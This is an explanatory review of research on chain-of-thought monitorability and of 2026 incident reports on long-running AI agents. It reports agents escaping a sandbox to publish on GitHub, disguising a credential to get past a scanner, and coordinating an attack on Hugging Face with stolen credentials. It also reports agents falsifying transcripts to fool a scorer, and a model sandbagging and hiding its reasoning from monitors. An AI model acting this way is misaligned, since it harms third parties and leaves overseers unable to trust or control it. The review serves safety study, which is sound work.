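Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, used a reward that penalizes disagreement, in either direction, between a judgment of the model's final answer and a judgment of its reasoning. Each training prompt had an addition that might sway the model, such as a tentative answer, new evidence or an incentive to deceive. A judge model saw only the final answer and decided whether it matched the outcome the addition was meant to produce. In a separate call, the same judge saw only the reasoning and decided whether it cited the addition as a reason and committed to that outcome.

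| | Reasoning commits to the outcome | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer produces the outcome | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't | −2 | 0 |

They also tried two methods that don't use this reward. In both, a frozen copy of the model gets extra instructions to explain how the addition affected it. In one, the trained model imitates the copy's answers. In the other, the trained model writes its own answers, and the copy's predictions guide each token of its reasoning.

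Fu and colleagues tested the methods on three models with three different monitors, using 12 tasks held out of training. The table shows how much the monitoring score, which runs from 0 to 100, increased, as a range across the monitors.

| Model | Imitation | Agreement reward | Token guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.5–8.6 | 2.8–7.9 | 4.2–8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.0–3.7 | 0.8–5.8 | 0.0–5.4 |
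| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | 7.4–19.5 | 9.2–30.5 | 2.8–11.4 |

The score rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor, although some gains were negligible and scores fell on some individual tasks. Mistral had the most room to improve because its scores started at 43 to 48, while the Qwen models started at 60 to 76.

In one example, training made the model's reasoning predict its action but left the action just as deceptive. The prompt gave Qwen3.5-9B the role of product manager for a privacy app that secretly collected user data, and warned that downloads might suffer if the app's description didn't highlight privacy. Before training, the model reasoned that it must refuse to deceive people, then advertised privacy anyway. After training with any of the methods, it wrote that the pressure for downloads was its reason, and again advertised privacy. The monitors had flagged the original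 reasoning in one of 12 judgments, and they flagged the new reasoning every time.

The reward could even encourage such actions, since open deception earns 4 points and an honest refusal earns nothing. Suppose a model gives in to the pressure with probability *q* and commits to doing so in its reasoning with probability *s*, and the two are independent. Its average reward is then

4*qs* − 2*q*(1 − *s*) − 2(1 − *q*)*s* = 8*qs* − 2*q* − 2*s*

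Giving in more often raises this average whenever *s* is above 1/4, so a model that is already fairly open about its motives would gain by giving in more. Developers who used such a reward would need to track how often the bad behavior occurs as well as how visible it is.

Fu and colleagues also show that the usual score can overstate what a monitor detects, because some of the flagged actions would have happened without the added pressure. Suppose an agent advertises privacy in 80 of 100 runs with the pressure and 20 of 100 without it, and the monitor flags 48 of the 80. The pressure caused at least 60 of those 80. At best, all 48 flags fall on these 60 runs, and the monitor detects 80% of them. At worst, 20 of the flags fall on the other 20 runs, and the monitor detects only 28 of the 60, or 47%. The usual score assumes the best case. When they recalculated the gains with the worst case,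 26 of the 27 combinations still improved.

The models were small, and software built and checked most of the training data. The tests covered only additions to the prompt, so they don't show whether the reasoning became a better guide to actions with other causes. Fu and colleagues also didn't test models that were trying to evade the monitor.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* uses a reward that doesn't depend on a list of behaviors to look for. In one experiment, the model translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and makes 16 attempts at each. It earns more when the reasoning in an attempt helps pick out that attempt's output from the other 15. Fu and colleagues object that this can also reward details unrelated to the behavior a monitor is meant to detect.

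Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed how the model learns from it. In their most consistent method, only the reasoning tokens directly affect the parameter update, which encourages the model to produce its answer through the reasoning. In code repair, the model still learned to write lookup tables, but its reasoning now often contained them. In the math experiment, it followed wrong hints about as often as the ordinary model did, and the hint was still visible in its reasoning in about 90% of those cases at the end of training. In this setting, the more revealing reasoning did not change the model's accuracy without hints.

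None of these methods has been tried on an agent's plan for a long task. There, a reward for agreement between plan and actions would have to compare each action with the latest version of the plan, or it would penalize agents for dropping steps that turn out to be unnecessary. An agent could also earn the reward by writing only plans that are easy to keep, such as a promise to fix the bug, which would match its actions but predict almost nothing about them.

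## OpenAI's long-running agents in 2026: what they wrote and what they did

Most of the experiments on readable reasoning used small models and short tasks. In 2026 OpenAI and outside investigators reported on much more capable agents that worked for hours or days, some of which broke rules. Several wrote plainly what they were doing, in one case well over a day before its worst actions. Their written doubts predicted their behavior less well, because agents that recognized an action as out of bounds usually took it anyway. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, writes down less of its reasoning.

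OpenAI and the investigators chose these incidents because something had gone wrong. OpenAI also wrote most of the accounts and could redact the main independent one. The incidents can show that stated intentions matched actions in particular runs, but not how often they match.

### Two incidents with an internal model

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods and gave to a limited group of employees. In one evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat program, but the contest's instructions call for a public submission on GitHub. The model found a better training method, spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox (the restricted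 environment it ran in), and published the result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step.

OpenAI quotes none of the model's reasoning from this run, so outsiders can't tell whether the model stated its plan before acting. The two sets of instructions conflicted, so an observer who had read both could have expected either outcome, but anyone watching the model's actions had an hour's warning.

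In the other incident, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it contained an access credential, so the model disguised the credential. It stated in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that the disguise was meant to get around the scanner, a purpose that was hard to see from the separate commands. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model wrote this before or after it acted, or whether anyone read it in time to step in.

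OpenAI paused access to the model and changed how it monitors such agents. Many of its controls had checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would approve. The new monitor checks the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. The comparison is rough because the model didn't necessarily repeat the same misbehavior in the replays.

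OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. When it trained the model to remember them, the model kept to its limits for longer, a benefit similar to that of reminders in SWE-agent. This training result is some evidence that developers can strengthen the influence of earlier text on an agent's later actions by training for it directly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

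In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. The instructions warned that any other approach would fail. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the target can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had released to the public. This account comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent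 six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the original reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files.

Predicting what the agents would do required reading their text. Early on, they worked out how to produce the correct answers without using the specified flaw. But they had concluded from the benchmark's published paper that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI ran no such check. Someone who knew this but had not read the agents' text would have expected them to submit their answers and finish. Instead, they spent days working on ways to fool the scorer, because of a false belief that could be seen only in their text.

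The text also gave early warning of the attack. At about 8:00 on 9 July, the agent that had started the main message board considered asking whether anyone had credentials for Hugging Face, because it wanted to read a restricted dataset there, and then posted about this. About 26 hours later, another agent announced that it had found working credentials. The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at about 4:40 on 11 July, nearly 45 hours after the first message. A reader of the board would have known that the agents wanted access to Hugging Face but not how far they would get, since the original request concerned one dataset and they eventually reached private databases and code. METR didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation had worked.

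Messages probably also affected what other agents did. After one agent confirmed that the method worked and posted it, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. Another agent had been handing out work on the board for days, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs had received assignments that traced back to it. Like a plan file that carries decisions into a later context window, the messages gave agents information they couldn't get from their own history. Nobody edited a message to test its effect, but the timing makes it likely that messages influenced the agents.

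### Doubts, promises and false records

The agents' written reservations were much less predictive of what they did. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often recognized such behavior as unintended, and it found none that decided the attack was part of the task. One agent called another's activity malicious and stayed out. A second worried about the ethics of rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers and left them running, but kept using stolen credentials. Doubts about a specific step could therefore stop an agent from taking it, but agents rarely stopped because they recognized that the attack was out of scope.

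Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. An observer who knew this figure could predict that any given agent would join and usually be right, so reading the agent's reasoning could remove at most about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether it would join. But nobody had the figure in advance, and an observer who expected agents to stay within their task would have learned far more from the reasoning.

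Agents also made commitments to one another. One wanted to replace a missing shared file that belonged to an unresponsive teammate. It announced a countdown, received no objection and uploaded its copy, and the teammate later thanked it. Another proposed that agents set up scripts to report on the scorer after they had submitted their work. It prepared a script, then reasoned that the risk to its own task was too high and deleted it minutes before submitting. An observer could have predicted the deletion from its later reasoning but not from its original proposal.

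Some of the text that agents wrote for outsiders was false. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository, under an innocuous but inaccurate description. Others learned to falsify parts of their transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, all in small tests. These agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but they seemed to make no effort to alter their chains of thought, which a scorer with the full transcript could also have read. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's practice of avoiding training on the chain of thought may have taught them to disregard whether graders read it.

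The falsified entries show that a record of an agent's actions isn't always more reliable than its reasoning. In one test, the transcript showed an ordinary command returning an unexpected result, but the agent's reasoning made clear that the falsification had worked.

METR's evidence has several weaknesses. OpenAI selected nearly all of the transcripts by searching for traces of the message board, so most agents that never found it are missing. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning, and the rest are paraphrases. There was so much text that METR had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, and the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Its summary of the harmful change to the repository didn't make clear that the agent had been deceptive. An automated monitor that reads agents' plans could make the same mistake.

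### GPT-6 Astra reveals less

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists a decrease in monitorability among the most important safety findings about Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the measurements, for which OpenAI used its 2025 evaluations and three newer tests, and again scored the monitor with g-mean². In the first set of results, OpenAI did nothing to encourage Astra to hide its reasoning.

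| What the monitor could see | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
| Both | Lower at most lengths |

OpenAI reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability for Astra, and plots it against the length of the reasoning instead of giving one figure. Most of the decrease arises because Astra writes shorter chains of thought, sometimes empty or nearly empty, that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. On several tests, the decrease largely disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of equal length.

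In other tests, which used coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't consider this clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but someone who read Astra's description as a plan would have expected legitimate work.

Only some of Astra's better results for actions are good news. In some tests, its final answers more often acknowledged a hint that had influenced them, which is a real improvement. In another, OpenAI gave the models a secret task of leaking confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid the figures less skillfully than Sol did.

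OpenAI then tested Astra under adversarial conditions, with instructions to control or disguise its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran related tests. The table combines both sets of results.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning (OpenAI, 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Obeys such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
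| Length of math competition problems it solves half the time without writing any reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Monitor reading the reasoning detects deliberate wrong answers, after instructions to hide them | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |

The third row matters most for plans, because a model that can do more work without writing has less need to write a plan. AISI warns that the Astra figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

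In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI merely told Astra that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer. Some successful attacks contained no reasoning. A monitor that read both the reasoning and the actions still caught every successful attack.

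Actions reveal less when misbehavior looks like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on software tasks, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which saw the full trajectory, caught fewer than half the cases. It caught 2.1% when Astra was also told to avoid detection.

OpenAI asked the models to secretly solve difficult math problems while they worked on software. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to everything always noticed. This supports the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, though fewer tasks are that hard for Astra.

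Users also see less of the reasoning than OpenAI does. In AISI's long simulated cybersecurity runs, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries OpenAI's service normally provides were missing. AISI could generally understand the original reasoning, though Astra used a more compressed style with more unclear phrases.

### What might have caused the change

OpenAI hasn't identified why Astra became better at controlling its reasoning. The ability rose especially during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models, and the increase coincided with a greater ability to work without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. If so, keeping automated graders away from the reasoning removes one incentive to make the text look good, but isn't enough to keep it useful for monitoring.

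Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once before producing a token. A 60-layer model that ran through its layers four times could in principle do 240 dependent steps before writing anything. OpenAI is quite confident that changes in architecture didn't cause Astra's increased control over its reasoning. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried more about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

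### Stated limits and ordinary work

AISI's simulations of difficult cybersecurity challenges suggest that, as in the Hugging Face attack, an agent can write about a limit and then ignore it. In a subset of runs likely to provoke violations, Astra always considered what its instructions allowed, but it often attacked outside targets anyway. Across the main test, it attacked them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The instructions were therefore a better guide to its behavior than the fact that it had thought about them. Astra often wrote, correctly, that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently with real targets.

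OpenAI's largest test used more ordinary work, 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff. The company kept each conversation up to its last turn and had Sol and Astra each redo that turn with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 73 of Sol's turns and 34 of Astra's. The monitor may have missed more of Astra's violations because Astra reveals less in its reasoning. But this would explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's violations less than half as often as Sol's, which seems unlikely for conspicuous actions such as altering a safeguard on a company's live software.

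OpenAI didn't report how often the models in these tasks took the steps they had described. The company could count this because the simulated turns contain both reasoning and actions, including the more than 99% of turns that its monitor didn't flag as serious.
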